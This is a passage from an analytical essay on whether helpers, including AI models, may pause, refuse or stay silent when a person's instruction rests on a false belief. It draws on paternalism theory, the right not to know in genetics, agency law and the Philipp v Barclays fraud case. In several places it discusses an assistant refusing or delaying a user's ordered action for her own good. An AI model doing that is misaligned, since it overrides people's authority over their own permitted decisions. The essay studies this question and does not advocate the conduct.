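Under all three definitions, the assistant is not paternalistic if it complies in silence, but it can still treat Ana badly, since she may lose both the room and the conference. The first row would also change if the assistant kept quiet because it thought a week at home would be good for her. Dworkin counts withholding information for someone's own good as paternalistic if that person has a right to the information.

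The definitions give different answers when the assistant pauses and tells Ana. The pause delays something she ordered, without her consent and for her sake, so it seems to meet Dworkin's conditions, though only just. One could also argue that a delay that makes no difference to her doesn't interfere with her liberty at all. The pause isn't paternalistic by Shiffrin's definition. The assistant claims to know better than Ana where the conference is, but she has no authority over the location, and the assistant leaves the decision about the room to her.

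Groll's definition is stricter. An order is supposed to exclude questions about what is good for the person who gives it, and the assistant has delayed Ana's order to raise such a question. But Groll says, in discussing presents, that people usually give their friends tacit permission to buy them things for their own good, and can withdraw it. Most people presumably also allow an assistant to point out a mistake before acting on it. If Ana has said, "Just do what I ask and don't query it", she has withdrawn that permission, and the pause is paternalistic.

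Dworkin's definition of paternalism requires interference, and an assistant's refusal may not count as that. He describes a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to another child with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. Dworkin doesn't think this interferes with the first child's liberty, since the child had no legal claim to the money. Similarly, if Ana can cancel the room herself in two minutes, the assistant hardly restricts her by refusing to do it. If only the assistant can access the booking, its refusal prevents her from cancelling and is clearly paternalistic.

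For Shiffrin, the refusal is paternalistic even if Ana can call the hotel herself, because the assistant refuses on the ground that it knows better than she does about something that is hers to decide. It is also paternalistic by Groll's definition, since the assistant acts for her good and doesn't treat her will as decisive. Groll allows that a doctor may have legitimate reasons for declining to operate that are unrelated to the patient. Similarly, an assistant could refuse to cancel Ana's room because its employer doesn't let it handle refunds, but not because it thinks the trip would do her good.

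## False beliefs a person prefers to keep, and the right not to know

Ana may be disappointed to learn that her conference is still in Lisbon, but she would hardly say the assistant harmed her by telling her. People care much more about some other false beliefs. In an invented example, Irene asks her assistant to write a speech for her grandfather's memorial on Saturday. She wants it to tell how he rowed out in the storm of 1951 and saved four fishermen, and she shares family papers so the assistant can get the dates right. The papers include the official report on the wreck, which names a neighbor as the rower, and a hospital bill that indicates her grandfather was sixty miles away that night.

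If the assistant writes the speech as asked, Irene will tell a roomful of people something false. If it tells her what the report says, it permanently takes away a story she has loved since childhood, and she could reasonably complain that she hadn't asked for an investigation.

Asking what Irene would want if she knew the truth doesn't help much. If she had read the report, she probably wouldn't want to tell the story, but she might also wish that nobody had shown her the report. By then, she could no longer choose not to know. On the adviser model, the informed Irene can at least recommend that nobody tell the actual Irene. But if she also recommends leaving out the rescue, the assistant can hardly follow both recommendations, because the actual Irene would notice that the rescue was missing from the draft and ask why.

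A helper who tells Irene because people ought to know the truth about their own families may also be acting paternalistically. In *Knowing and Not-knowing for your own good*, Bullock discusses *epistemic paternalism*, the view that it is justified to interfere with someone's inquiry when this is likely to improve what they know or believe. Its defenders have to explain why the improvement is valuable, and Bullock argues that they face a dilemma between saying that it adds to the person's well-being and saying that it is valuable as knowledge. The appeal to well-being is weak in Irene's case because she may be worse off for knowing.

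### A right that grew up around genetic testing

Most of the debate about such wishes concerns genetic tests, which can show that a healthy person is likely to develop a disease nobody can treat. When James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had his genome sequenced, he asked not to be told whether he carried a gene variant linked to Alzheimer's disease. Davies and Savulescu (2020) discuss a similar example from the bioethicist Roberto Andorno, in which a study participant named Peter declines to learn whether he has mutations that may cause Alzheimer's.

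Two international texts recognize a person's wish not to be informed. Article 10 of the Council of Europe's *Convention on Human Rights and Biomedicine* (1997), usually called the Oviedo Convention, entitles everyone to know any information collected about their health, but adds that "the wishes of individuals not to be so informed shall be observed". Article 5(c) of UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights* (1997) says that people have a right to choose whether they hear their genetic test results and what those results imply, and that this right "should be respected".

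Unlike the declaration, the Convention is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. It also covers health information of every kind. But the same article lets national law restrict both the right to know and the wish not to know, in exceptional cases, "in the interests of the patient". So a state may sometimes allow doctors to tell patients, for their own good, things they asked not to hear.

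Neither text covers a family story about a boat, but both raise the question of whether people must say they don't want to know, which matters for Irene. Andorno thinks they must. Patients ordinarily have a right to know and doctors a duty to inform them, so he treats the right not to know as an exception that a patient activates by an explicit choice. Graeme Laurie, a legal scholar, bases this right on privacy instead. He thinks an unwanted revelation can intrude on people who never expressed a wish, so anyone who wants to reveal something should first consider how serious it is, whether anything can be done about it and how the person might react.

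Irene hasn't expressed a wish either way. On Andorno's approach, the assistant can tell her. On Laurie's, it needs a reason, but it has a fairly good one because she is about to repeat the story in public.

### Whether autonomy can support a choice not to know

Davies and Savulescu observe that people often dispute whether there is a right not to know at all, whereas disagreements about the right to know are over its limits. Those who defend a right not to know and those who reject it both appeal to autonomy.

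Andorno thinks respecting people's autonomy includes letting them decide what to learn about themselves. A doctor who honors Peter's refusal isn't being paternalistic, as doctors were in the past, because Peter made the decision. Andorno adds that the right not to know ultimately protects people from psychological harm, and that patients don't have to prove the information would harm them.

Takala (1999) argues in *The Right to Genetic Ignorance Confirmed* that liberal societies should recognize a right to remain ignorant alongside the right to know. Dive (2021) reports in *From a Right to a Preference* that Takala points out that nobody can know everything, so people should be free to choose which information to base their decisions on. They may choose badly, but "people are allowed to be foolish in liberal societies".

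The philosopher David Ost thinks a right to refuse information is incoherent. In Dive's summary, his argument has three steps:

1. People have rights because they are autonomous.
2. Nobody is autonomous without being rational.
3. Refusing information is irrational, so anyone who refuses it isn't autonomous and has no right to refuse.

The third step is hard to accept in Peter's case. If he can do nothing about the result, it may be rational to prefer ten cheerful years to ten anxious ones. The argument would also imply that people lose their rights when they make one irrational choice, and they don't.

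Rosamond Rhodes makes a more moderate objection. She compares people who refuse relevant genetic information to someone who chooses to drive blindfolded. By remaining ignorant, she says, "I am choosing to leave whatever happens to chance" (quoted in Taylor, 2024, *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*). She thinks autonomy also brings responsibilities, so people must inform themselves when they have a decision to make and the information is significant, especially if their choice affects relatives or close friends.

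Takala and Häyry (2000), in *Genetic ignorance, moral obligations and social duties*, reply that Rhodes's ideas, which she draws from Kant and Aristotle, can help only with private morality, not public policy. For instance, Peter might owe it to his sister to find out even if the state has no right to make him.

Even if Rhodes is wrong and people have no duty to know, it doesn't follow that they have a right not to know. Dive accuses Takala of making this inference. People have no duty to know tomorrow's weather, for example, but a neighbor who tells them it will rain doesn't violate their rights. Dive thinks it is better for doctors to treat the wish not to know as a preference and weigh it against other considerations.

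Jason Hanna's *In Our Best Interest* (2018) also discusses people who prefer ignorance for its own sake. Hanna doubts that ignorance makes any difference to when we may intervene. Suppose someone claims that Peter's refusal isn't autonomous because he made it without knowing the result. Hanna says this "would imply that one can never voluntarily choose not to inform oneself" (quoted in Taylor).

That seems right, and it is awkward for soft paternalists, who usually allow others to interfere when a choice is uninformed. If they tell Peter his result so that he can plan his life with full information, they override a choice he made deliberately. They could answer that Peter knows what kind of fact he is refusing and roughly what it might mean for him, and that this is enough to make his choice informed. A climber who won't look at the forecast may also differ from Peter, because he probably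 doesn't value ignorance for its own sake and just doesn't want a reason to cancel the climb.

A choice not to know can therefore be autonomous, but it may still interfere with the person's other plans. Dive describes an example from Harris and Keywood's *Ignorance, information and autonomy* (2001). A doctor learns from a test done by mistake that a patient is HIV positive. The patient doesn't want to know his status and wants to go on having unprotected sex with several partners, but he also wants not to harm them. His ignorance frustrates that last desire, so Harris and Keywood think it compromises his autonomy. They contrast this with joining a religious order, which also limits a person's future choices but is compatible with autonomy.

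Harris and Keywood conclude that no right to ignorance overrides other people's claims, though they don't think doctors must always force the truth on people. They find it more plausible that people have a right to decline responsibility for decisions that others try to impose on them. Such a right would apply to helpers too. If Irene told her assistant to keep anything upsetting from her, she would be leaving it to decide what would upset her, and it could reasonably ask her to be more specific. Dryla (2012), in *Prawo do niewiedzy a autonomia*, criticizes the idea of autonomy that Harris and Keywood rely on and doubts that it can be the highest value of medical ethics.

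### Having no belief and having a false one

Peter knows that he doesn't know whether he has the mutations, while Irene has no such doubt about the rescue. The difference is easy to miss because people call both "ignorance". Kornhauser's *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance* lists several meanings of the word, including having no belief, having an unjustified belief and disregarding a fact.

*Deliberate ignorance* usually means choosing not to learn a fact that is free or easy to find out. *Cassandra's Regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017) adds that the person must be aware of the question and care about the answer. By this definition, Peter is deliberately ignorant and Irene isn't, because it has never occurred to her to ask who was in the boat. At most, we can predict that she *would* have preferred not to ask, which is as uncertain as any other guess about what an informed person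 would want.

Philosophers also disagree about whether a false belief undermines a choice more than ignorance does. Taylor reports that Arnon Keren and Ori Lev think false beliefs compromise a person's autonomy but ignorance doesn't. Taylor thinks neither does, although either can undermine consent. He discusses an argument from Sarah Buss that suggests why a false belief might be worse. Irene means to honor a man for something he did, so if he didn't do it, there is a sense in which she never authorized the speech she is about to give. Peter doesn't know his result, but he isn't mistaken about what he is doing when he declines to learn it.

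Andorno's defense of the right depends on a similar point. Someone like Peter agrees to a test knowing what it is for and refuses only the result, so no treatment depends on his ignorance. But if a patient refuses a test that would show whether a drug is dangerous for them and still demands the drug, Andorno thinks the doctor should probably not prescribe it. Irene's request is closer to this patient's because she wants the assistant to write a speech that depends on the fact she doesn't know, although a speech is less dangerous than a drug.

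Suppose Irene had written, "Some people in town tell it differently. I don't want to go into that. Just write it the way my mother told it." She would be deliberately ignorant, much as Peter is. Her request would no longer rest on a false belief, since she would make it whether or not the story was true. The assistant could write "My mother always told us that he rowed out", which would be accurate.

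### How many people would rather not know

Standard economic models don't explain why anyone would refuse free information. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues point out in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that a person who can obtain and process information without expense or effort could look at it privately and use it perfectly. The expected-value calculation for Ana's hotel has the same limitation, because it counts only the results of her actions, not how she feels about knowing.

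To find out how common such refusals are, Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero surveyed nationally representative quota samples of 1,016 adults in Germany and 1,002 in Spain. Interviewers asked them face to face about ten events. The table shows answers from the German sample to eight of the questions.

| Would you want to know... | No |
|---|---|
| when your partner will die? | 89.5% |
| when you will die? | 87.7% |
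| whether your marriage will end in divorce? | 86.5% |
| the result of a soccer game you are watching on a recording? | 76.9% |
| what you are getting for Christmas? | 59.6% |
| whether there is life after death? | 56.9% |
| whether a sapphire you bought is genuine? | 48.6% |
| the sex of your child before birth? | 40.3% |

The Spanish figures were similar, averaging 1.5 percentage points lower. Only about 1% of participants in each country wanted to know everything.

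The sapphire question is the closest to Irene's situation. The buyer has paid €2,000 on a dealer's word and can't return the stone, so learning the truth wouldn't get the money back. Nearly half of the Germans would leave it untested. But the test costs €50, and some may just have wanted to save that money. Most of the other questions are about futures nobody can predict, so people could say no without giving up a real chance to find out. Everyone surveyed was also asked whether they wanted to know, and Irene hasn't been.

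Refusal rates are lower for real medical tests, typically between 10% and 30% according to Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero. They cite a study in Malawi in which 20% of adults at risk for HIV chose not to learn their test results, even when researchers offered them money. They also cite a 1993 finding that about 10% of Canadian adults with a family history of Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disease with no cure, declined a predictive test. That figure probably describes a narrower group than everyone at risk, since most people at risk are generally thought never to take the test.

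Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero distinguish four motives for deliberate ignorance:

- avoiding the bad feelings that bad news would bring
- keeping the pleasure of surprise and suspense
- gaining a strategic advantage, such as avoiding liability
- being fair, as when jurors don't hear about a defendant's earlier crimes

They draw some of these examples from Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel, who classified deliberate ignorance in 2016 by the functions it serves. The motive matters to a helper. An assistant has good reason to be gentle with Irene if she is protecting a memory, but less reason to cooperate if she suspects the story is false and wants to be able to say she didn't know.

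Their own theory covers the first two motives and relies on anticipated regret. For each possible answer *j*, the value of learning it is its benefit minus its emotional cost, compared with staying ignorant:

*vⱼ = vⱼ⁺ − vⱼ⁻*

People then focus on the answer with the largest value, positive or negative, and want to find out only if that value is positive. Suppose Irene would gain 5 points from learning that the records confirm the story and lose 20 from learning that they contradict it. By this rule she won't look, because the possible loss is larger than the possible gain. But if she is 95% sure that the story is true, the expected value of looking is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 20 = 3.75 points, so someone who went by that would look. The assistant has already read the report and knows that she would get the bad news.

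In the same surveys, the researchers also asked about paternity, which is closer to a family story than a date of death is. They said in 2017 that the results were similar. *Uncertainty about paternity*, their separate study of the topic, notes that men can now easily settle the question with a DNA test.

### Asking without telling

If the assistant asks Irene, "Would you like to know what's in the records about the rescue?", she will probably guess that the records don't match what she expects. Critics of the right not to know call it unworkable because people can't refuse information until they have heard that there is something to refuse.

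Andorno replies that a general awareness of risk is enough. This works for Peter, because the laboratory can offer him the result before anyone has seen it, so the offer reveals nothing about it. Irene's assistant would be asking after it has read the report, so the question itself could hint at what the report says.

How much the question reveals depends on how often the assistant asks it when the story is true. Suppose Irene thinks there is a 5% chance that the story is false, and she knows that the assistant always asks when a story is false and asks about a fraction *r* of true stories. After hearing the question, she should think the story is false with probability 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95*r*).

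| Share of true stories it asks about | Irene's estimate that hers is false |
|---|---|
| All | 5% |
| Half | 10% |
| One in five | 21% |
| One in twenty | 51% |
| None | 100% |

So the question is harmless if the assistant asks it every time, preferably in advance. When Irene first shared the folder, it could have written, "Family papers sometimes disagree with family stories. If I find anything like that, do you want to hear about it?" Medical counselors can do much the same before a genetic test. But everyone who wants a speech then has to answer an extra question, and some will start to wonder about stories they had never doubted. A person can also change their mind. In another of Andorno's examples, Barbara takes a test for a breast cancer mutation, becomes depressed about the decisions she might face, and asks her doctor three days later not to tell her the result.

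A helper could instead rely on a *general preference*. Andorno imagines a public register, like those for organ donors, where people could record whether they want to know their genetic status. An assistant could keep a similar setting, but the survey results suggest it would be a poor guide outside a narrow subject. Germans who didn't want to know when they would die usually didn't want to know the cause either (a correlation of 0.83). But not wanting to know when their partner would die was almost unrelated to whether they would test the sapphire (0.06). So an assistant can't infer much from a person's wish to avoid medical predictions about whether they want to hear about a wreck in 1951. People who set a general preference also can't foresee everything they won't be told because of it.

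Some writers on genomic medicine would give patients important results by default, without asking whether they want them. This is simple, and it may suit most people when a disease is treatable, but it overrides the wishes of those who would have refused.

If the assistant has already read the report without asking Irene whether she wanted to know what it says, it can make a *layered offer*, which reveals a little and lets her decide whether to hear more: "Some of the papers don't match the story about the boat. I can explain, or I can rewrite that part so it doesn't depend on them." This doesn't fully protect her ignorance, because she will learn that something is wrong. But she can still choose the speech about her grandfather's garden without opening the folder or learning that he was in the hospital and the neighbor did the rowing.

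If the assistant wrote "My mother always told us" without mentioning the papers, it would silently make a small substitution, because Irene asked for a plain account of the rescue. The audience would also still believe that he was in the boat. The wording would reveal nothing to Irene if the assistant used it for every family story, but she shared the papers to get the dates right, which suggests that she wants the speech to be accurate.

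### When the claim to ignorance gives way

The claim to a right not to know is weakest when ignorance endangers somebody else. Harris and Keywood think a doctor's duty to protect the partners of a patient with HIV is at least as strong as the duty to respect the patient's wish not to know. The World Medical Association's declaration on patients' rights makes an exception where another person's life is at stake, and French law makes one where others risk infection.

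Andorno would allow doctors to tell relatives about a patient's genetic results only in exceptional cases, when this is necessary to prevent serious harm and some treatment or prevention is available. Takala argues that relatives can often get the information they need without the patient having to hear it. So a helper may have reason to tell others who could be harmed without having reason to tell the person who prefers not to know.

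Nobody's health depends on Irene's speech, but if the local paper prints it, her grandfather will publicly get credit for what the neighbor did, and the neighbor's children may mind a great deal. Irene's wish to keep the story doesn't give her the right to give away credit that belongs to their father. She could avoid this by leaving out the boat, and she can decide to do that after hearing only the first layer of the assistant's offer.

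The claim is also weaker when the act is irreversible, though less clearly so, because telling someone is irreversible too. If the assistant says nothing before Saturday, it can still tell Irene on Sunday, but she can't take back the speech. Telling her on Thursday would let her change the speech, but she couldn't go back to believing the story. So it matters which loss is worse and whether she is likely to find out anyway.

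Suppose the harm to Irene is 20 points if she learns the truth privately and 50 if she hears it from a guest after her speech. If silence harms her only when a guest corrects her, telling her is better for her whenever the chance of a correction is above 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. The chance may well be higher than that if the neighbor's daughter is coming, and Irene's choice is then between hearing it from the assistant on Thursday and hearing it in front of her family on Saturday. At a small family dinner where nobody else knows about the report, the chance might be close to zero, and the assistant would have much less reason to press the matter, particularly if she had already asked it to leave the story alone.

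Even then, Irene is entitled only to the assistant's silence. If she later asks whether her grandfather was really in the boat, she is no longer choosing not to know, and the assistant should tell her what the report says.

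## What agency and banking law require when an instruction is mistaken

If Ana's assistant is a person, not a program, the assistant is probably her *agent* in the legal sense, because they have agreed that the assistant will act on her behalf and under her control. Agents have legal duties to the person they act for, called the *principal*, and several of these duties bear on what Ana's assistant should do about the hotel.

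In the United States, the duties come mainly from court decisions. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, has summarized them in three Restatements of Agency. Courts often follow the Restatements, even though they aren't statutes.

Section 8.09 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) requires an agent to follow all of the principal's lawful instructions. Taken alone, this rule supports cancelling the room.

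Agents' second duty is to interpret their instructions reasonably. Under section 2.01, agents have authority to act only when they reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants them to. Section 2.02, which Open Casebook's *Agency* (2025) reprints, adds authority to do whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. For example, an agent who has to drive a package across the country can buy gasoline on the principal's behalf. If agents know what the principal means by certain words, they must follow that meaning. Otherwise, they must interpret the words as a reasonable person in their position would, given the circumstances they have notice of. The assistant knows that the conference is still in Lisbon, so that fact affects how it should interpret Ana's message.

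The third duty, in section 8.11, is to make a reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent has reason to know the principal would want, or that are material to the agent's duties. Ana would surely want to know where the conference is. The duty doesn't cover facts that the principal has made clear they don't want, as Irene might have done about her grandfather. It also doesn't cover facts that the agent can't pass on without violating a superior duty to someone else, such as a duty to the organizers to keep the location confidential.

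Together, these duties favor disclosure. The assistant should tell Ana about the conference and then cancel if she still says to.

What Ana would want if she knew the truth has a smaller role. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances arise from which the agent should reasonably conclude that the principal "no longer would assent" to the act. If the conference really had moved online, and the organizers moved it back to Lisbon an hour after Ana wrote, the assistant's authority to cancel would probably end. It is less clear that the section covers a belief that was false from the start, since only the assistant's knowledge has changed. The assistant doesn't gain authority to do something else in either case, because under section 3.01 authority comes from what the principal has communicated. A good guess about what Ana would want may be a reason not to cancel her room,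 but it doesn't authorize the assistant to book a different one.

The rules are stricter when the agent has something to gain. Section 8.02 forbids agents to use their position to acquire a material benefit from a third party, which would include a travel agent's commission for keeping Ana's room. She can consent to the commission, but under section 8.06 the travel agent must first disclose any material facts that would reasonably affect her judgment, unless she has indicated that she already knows them or doesn't want to. So he can't defend himself just by claiming that Ana would have agreed if she had known the facts.

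### Clear words and unexpected facts

According to a comment to section 44 of the Second Restatement (1958), when an agent should realize "the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction, "ordinarily he is not authorized to act" and has to ask the principal for more definite instructions.

The Arizona Court of Appeals decided *Gardenhire v. Phoenix Title and Trust Co* (1970) on the basis of the comment. William Gardenhire and his former wife had sold their share of some land, and the buyers were paying in installments of at least $200 a month. He told the title company that handled the payments to send his share of each installment to her, to support their three children. In 1963, the buyers paid off everything they still owed, and the company sent her $9,749.31 without consulting him. A year later, he discovered that the welfare department had placed the children in foster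 homes. When he tried to stop the payments, he learned that none remained.

The court held that the company should have asked him first. His instructions described monthly child support, but they also allowed for the possibility that he would never receive any of the money himself. Once the buyers paid early, as the contract of sale allowed, the company could no longer be sure what he intended.

Gardenhire probably hadn't thought about what should happen if the buyers paid early, so he doesn't seem to have had a false belief. But the case shows that an unexpected fact can make apparently clear words ambiguous. A lawyer could try the same argument for Ana by treating her reason as an unstated condition, though this seems a little forced, since she identified the booking and said exactly what to do with it. The duty to pass on facts is a better basis for telling her, because it applies even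 when an instruction has only one possible meaning.

Zhao and colleagues cite the comment as a precedent for their standard for AI agents. The comment fits their example of a search that finds two reservations under one name better than it fits the case of a user who wrongly says a folder is empty.

The Supreme Court of Colorado (1935) held that the principal bears any loss if the agent interpreted an unclear instruction reasonably and had no reason to notice a problem. So if Ana's instruction is unclear and her assistant reasonably cancels the wrong one of her two Lisbon bookings, the assistant doesn't have to pay for it.

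### When there is no time to ask

If Ana is on a flight until after the hotel's deadline, the assistant still has to act on what it reasonably believes she wants.

In *Ryan v Bank of New South Wales* (1978), the Australian judge McGarvie described orders that nobody would reasonably expect an agent to obey to the letter. One example is a carrier who is told to leave goods on a factory's loading platform but finds the factory on fire. Another is a paymaster who is told to take the week's wages to the pay office but hears on the way that armed robbers have occupied it. Lord Leggatt quoted these examples in the UK Supreme Court's *Philipp v Barclays Bank UK PLC* (2023) and explained that even an unqualified contract term can have an exception too obvious to need stating.

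The carrier and the paymaster only have to refrain from acting, and obeying would obviously be a disaster. The assistant can also keep Ana's room by refraining from acting, though it is less obvious that she would want this. The assistant would have a reasonable case for keeping the room and telling her as soon as she lands.

It is harder to defend moving the 2:00 taxi to 2:20 for the man who was wrong about the length of his ride. His assistant could argue under section 2.02 that the later taxi serves his objective of catching his train without a long wait. But the same section requires an agent's understanding of the principal's objectives to be consistent with what the principal communicated, and the man asked for 2:00.

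### The Philipps and their bank

The *Philipp* case concerned a couple who lost most of their life savings because of a false belief. In February 2018, a fraudster told Robin Philipp that he worked for Britain's financial regulator alongside the National Crime Agency. He said he was investigating fraud at the bank HSBC and at Tilney, an investment firm that held much of Philipp's money. Over a series of phone calls, he convinced Philipp and his wife Fiona that they had to move their savings to "safe accounts". The police and the couple's bank, Barclays, then had several chances to stop them.

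| March 2018 | What the police or Barclays did | What the Philipps did |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | A detective visited and warned them that she believed someone was defrauding them | Declined to cooperate, and moved £950,000 from Tilney to Fiona's Barclays account |
| 10th | Barclays phoned Fiona to confirm a payment of £400,000 to the United Arab Emirates | Confirmed it |
| 13th | Barclays phoned again about a payment of £300,000 | Confirmed it |
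| 15th | The detective returned with a colleague and said that the suspected fraud had affected more people | Said they wanted nothing to do with the police |
| 19th | Barclays, which had heard from the police on the 16th, refused to pay another £250,000 | Called its fraud department and falsely claimed that the delay would lose them a contract |
| 26th | The detective visited a third time | Realized that they were victims of fraud |

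Barclays' phone calls to Fiona had little chance of working, because the bank only asked her to confirm that she had requested the payment and wanted to go ahead. She did want to, and Ana would likewise say yes if the assistant read her request back to her.

The detective told the couple the truth, but the fraudster had persuaded them not to cooperate with the police. He also made one of his calls appear to come from the detective's number. Telling people the facts is much less effective when somebody else is working hard to keep them deceived. The third visit convinced them, but by then £700,000 was gone. Barclays didn't try to recall it until the end of May, and the attempt failed.

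Fiona Philipp sued Barclays, arguing that it should not have carried out her instructions if it had reasonable grounds to believe that somebody was defrauding her. A High Court judge dismissed the claim without a trial, but the Court of Appeal allowed it to continue.

The Court of Appeal relied on *Barclays Bank v Quincecare*, a case from 1988 about a company that borrowed money to buy four chemist's shops. Its chairman had the bank send the loan to a firm of solicitors, who passed it on to an American account, and so he stole it. The judge, Steyn, said a bank must hold off from carrying out an order while it has reasonable grounds to believe that the order is an attempt to misappropriate the company's funds. Lawyers call this the *Quincecare duty*. (The bank won anyway, because nothing should have made it suspicious.)

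Steyn thought the bank had two conflicting duties, to carry out orders promptly and to take reasonable care. He resolved the conflict by weighing efficient banking against preventing fraud. In the Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss saw no reason why the same reasoning couldn't protect a customer whom a fraudster had tricked into giving the order herself. Whether Barclays owed Fiona Philipp such a duty would depend on evidence about banking practice, so there had to be a trial.

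### Why the UK Supreme Court disagreed

The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision in July 2023. Lord Leggatt argued mainly that the two duties can't conflict. A bank has a strict duty to carry out a customer's clear and valid instructions. Its duty to take care applies only when it has some choice about how to carry them out, or when the instruction is unclear or might not come from the customer.

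Lord Leggatt gave the example of a customer who sent a telegram to stop a check. It named the right payee and amount but the wrong check number, and the bank paid the check. In 1926, the Court of Appeal held that the bank should have asked the customer which check he meant. The House of Lords accepted that banks must take this kind of care but thought this bank had done enough. Lord Leggatt also quoted an earlier judge's advice that an agent may need to clear up an obvious ambiguity "if time permits". But Fiona Philipp had made no such slip, and Barclays knew exactly which payments she wanted.

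Fiona Philipp's lawyers argued that she hadn't "really intended" to send money to criminals. Lord Leggatt replied that an intention based on a mistaken belief is no less real, even if someone else's lie caused the mistake. The law may let people escape the consequences of a mistake, but that doesn't mean they never intended what they did. The fraud gave Philipp the right to demand her money back from the fraudster, but not from a bank that hadn't deceived her.

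This distinction matters for any request that rests on a false belief. Someone who keeps Ana's hotel room can't say that she never really asked to cancel it. They have to argue that something else matters more than her request, or that they should find out whether she still wants to cancel.

Lord Leggatt also objected to Steyn's method of weighing one policy against another. A court deciding a contract claim has to work out what the parties agreed, and customers and banks don't ordinarily agree that the bank will protect customers from fraud. In his view, Parliament and the regulators should decide whether banks bear these losses.

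The judgment therefore favours carrying out the instruction, but it gives only limited support to the general view that helpers should do what people say. Lord Leggatt accepted that a bank and its customer could agree to a different rule, and he decided only which rule applies when they have not. An assistant who knows Ana well may have a different understanding with her. A duty to make a payment also does not prevent a bank from telling the customer that it suspects fraud.

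### Why a dishonest agent is different

Lord Leggatt thought the *Quincecare* rule was right but that Steyn had given the wrong reason for it. In his view, when a company lets its chairman give orders to its bank, it doesn't authorize him to steal from the company, so a dishonest order from him isn't the company's order.

This holds even when the written authority seems unlimited. In the 1920s, Sir Harold Reckitt gave his solicitor, Lord Terrington, power to sign checks for him while he was abroad, and told his bank that the power applied "without restriction". Terrington used it to buy himself a Rolls-Royce. The House of Lords held that Reckitt's words couldn't sensibly mean that Terrington could spend the money on himself.

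A bank usually can't tell that an agent is dishonest, so it can rely on the agent's *apparent authority*, which arises when the customer presents the agent as someone who can give orders. Once the bank has notice of something that would make a reasonable banker ask questions, it can no longer rely on that authority and must check whether the customer authorized the payment. If it pays without checking and the customer had not authorized it, the bank can't take the money from the customer's account.

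The rule also protects individuals, for example when one holder of a joint account tries to defraud the other. Similarly, a bank may have to make inquiries if it has good reason to think a customer lacks the mental capacity to manage her own money.

Checking with the customer serves a different purpose when a dishonest chairman misdirects a company's money than when a caller tricks a customer into sending her own. If the company's other directors learn of the chairman's order, they can say that the company never gave it. In the caller's case, Barclays did check with Fiona Philipp, and she confirmed that the payment instruction was hers.

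### When a bank may hold back

A bank doesn't have to break the law for a customer. It can't help an executor steal from an estate, for example. If it suspects a payment would launder criminal money, it has to get official permission before making it. It must also act honestly toward the customer.

A reasonable fear of legal liability doesn't entitle a bank to refuse a customer's payment. In a New Zealand case that Lord Leggatt discusses, a bank refused a payment because it reasonably believed that making it would help someone commit a breach of trust. The customer's claim against the bank succeeded because there was no evidence of wrongdoing. A bank that refuses a payment because of its own false belief may therefore be liable to the customer.

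The contract can give the bank more freedom. Barclays' terms allowed but did not require it to refuse a payment that it reasonably thought was connected to fraud, so it could safely block the third transfer. Without that term, Fiona Philipp might have been able to sue the bank if the refusal had caused her a loss.

The exception most relevant to Ana comes from *Ryan*. McGarvie thought a bank shouldn't carry out an order if a reasonable banker would know that the customers wouldn't want it carried out "if they were aware of the circumstances known to the bank". This test is very close to minimal correction, limited to facts that the bank knows and the customers don't.

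Lord Leggatt left open whether the test is right, because he didn't need to decide. But he said that if the police give a bank reliable information that a fraudster has tricked a customer, it may be right for the bank to wait until it has told the customer and checked that she wants to go ahead. So even where he gave some weight to what an informed customer would want, he treated it as a reason to tell her and let her decide.

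He thought the test couldn't have helped Fiona Philipp before the police contacted Barclays on March 16. She knew about the large deposit and the size and destination of the payments, and she knew she had never dealt with the companies receiving them. Barclays had no information about the transactions that she lacked.

This is true of the individual facts, but a bank that handles many fraud cases may know that together they suggest fraud. A customer could know that she is sending £400,000 to a foreign company she has never dealt with, without knowing that fraudsters often ask for payments of this kind. If a bank's general experience of fraud counts as a circumstance known to it, the test would require warnings much more often. It would also make the bank's duty less certain, because somebody would have to decide which patterns are suspicious enough to require a warning.

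The court let Fiona Philipp continue with one part of her claim, that Barclays should have tried sooner to get the money back, though the chance of recovering anything seemed slim. It held that Barclays couldn't have tried to reverse the payments before March 27, when she reported the fraud, because that would have contradicted her orders. After that, the bank arguably should have asked whether she wanted it to try, since she obviously would have said yes.

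### Time to tell, and who pays

Scams of this kind cost British customers £583 million in 2021, according to a Payment Systems Regulator figure reported by Tobin and Ridley. In 2016, the Consumers' Association had complained to regulators that banks had too little incentive to protect customers who authorized payments to fraudsters. A voluntary code began to provide refunds in some cases in 2019, but it didn't cover international payments, and only ten payment firms, including Barclays, had signed it by July 2023.

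Parliament then passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which required the regulator to make refunds compulsory for some payments. The scheme started on October 7, 2024. It refunds up to £85,000 per claim to consumers, charities and very small businesses that fraudsters trick into making certain payments within the UK. The sending and receiving firms each pay half of the refund. A firm can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, for instance by ignoring a specific warning from the bank or the police, unless the customer was vulnerable. The regulator planned to review the scheme after a year, so these terms may have changed by 2026.

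With refunds, the bank still makes the payment the customer asked for, but banks share most of the loss if the customer's reason for paying turns out to be false. This gives banks a reason to warn customers more effectively, as the Consumers' Association wanted. Refunds might also make some customers less careful, though few people would risk their savings on the chance of getting one. The Philipps would still get no refund, because they sent their money abroad.

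A second reform gives banks more time to warn customers about suspected fraud. Banks previously had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day, which could be too soon to investigate a suspicious one. Since October 30, 2024, regulations have let them take up to four business days over certain payments within the UK. To use the extra time, a bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is deceiving the customer, and must need the time to contact the customer or the police. It must normally tell the customer about the delay and the reasons for it. This power only lets the bank delay a payment, unlike the clause in Barclays' contract that lets it refuse one.

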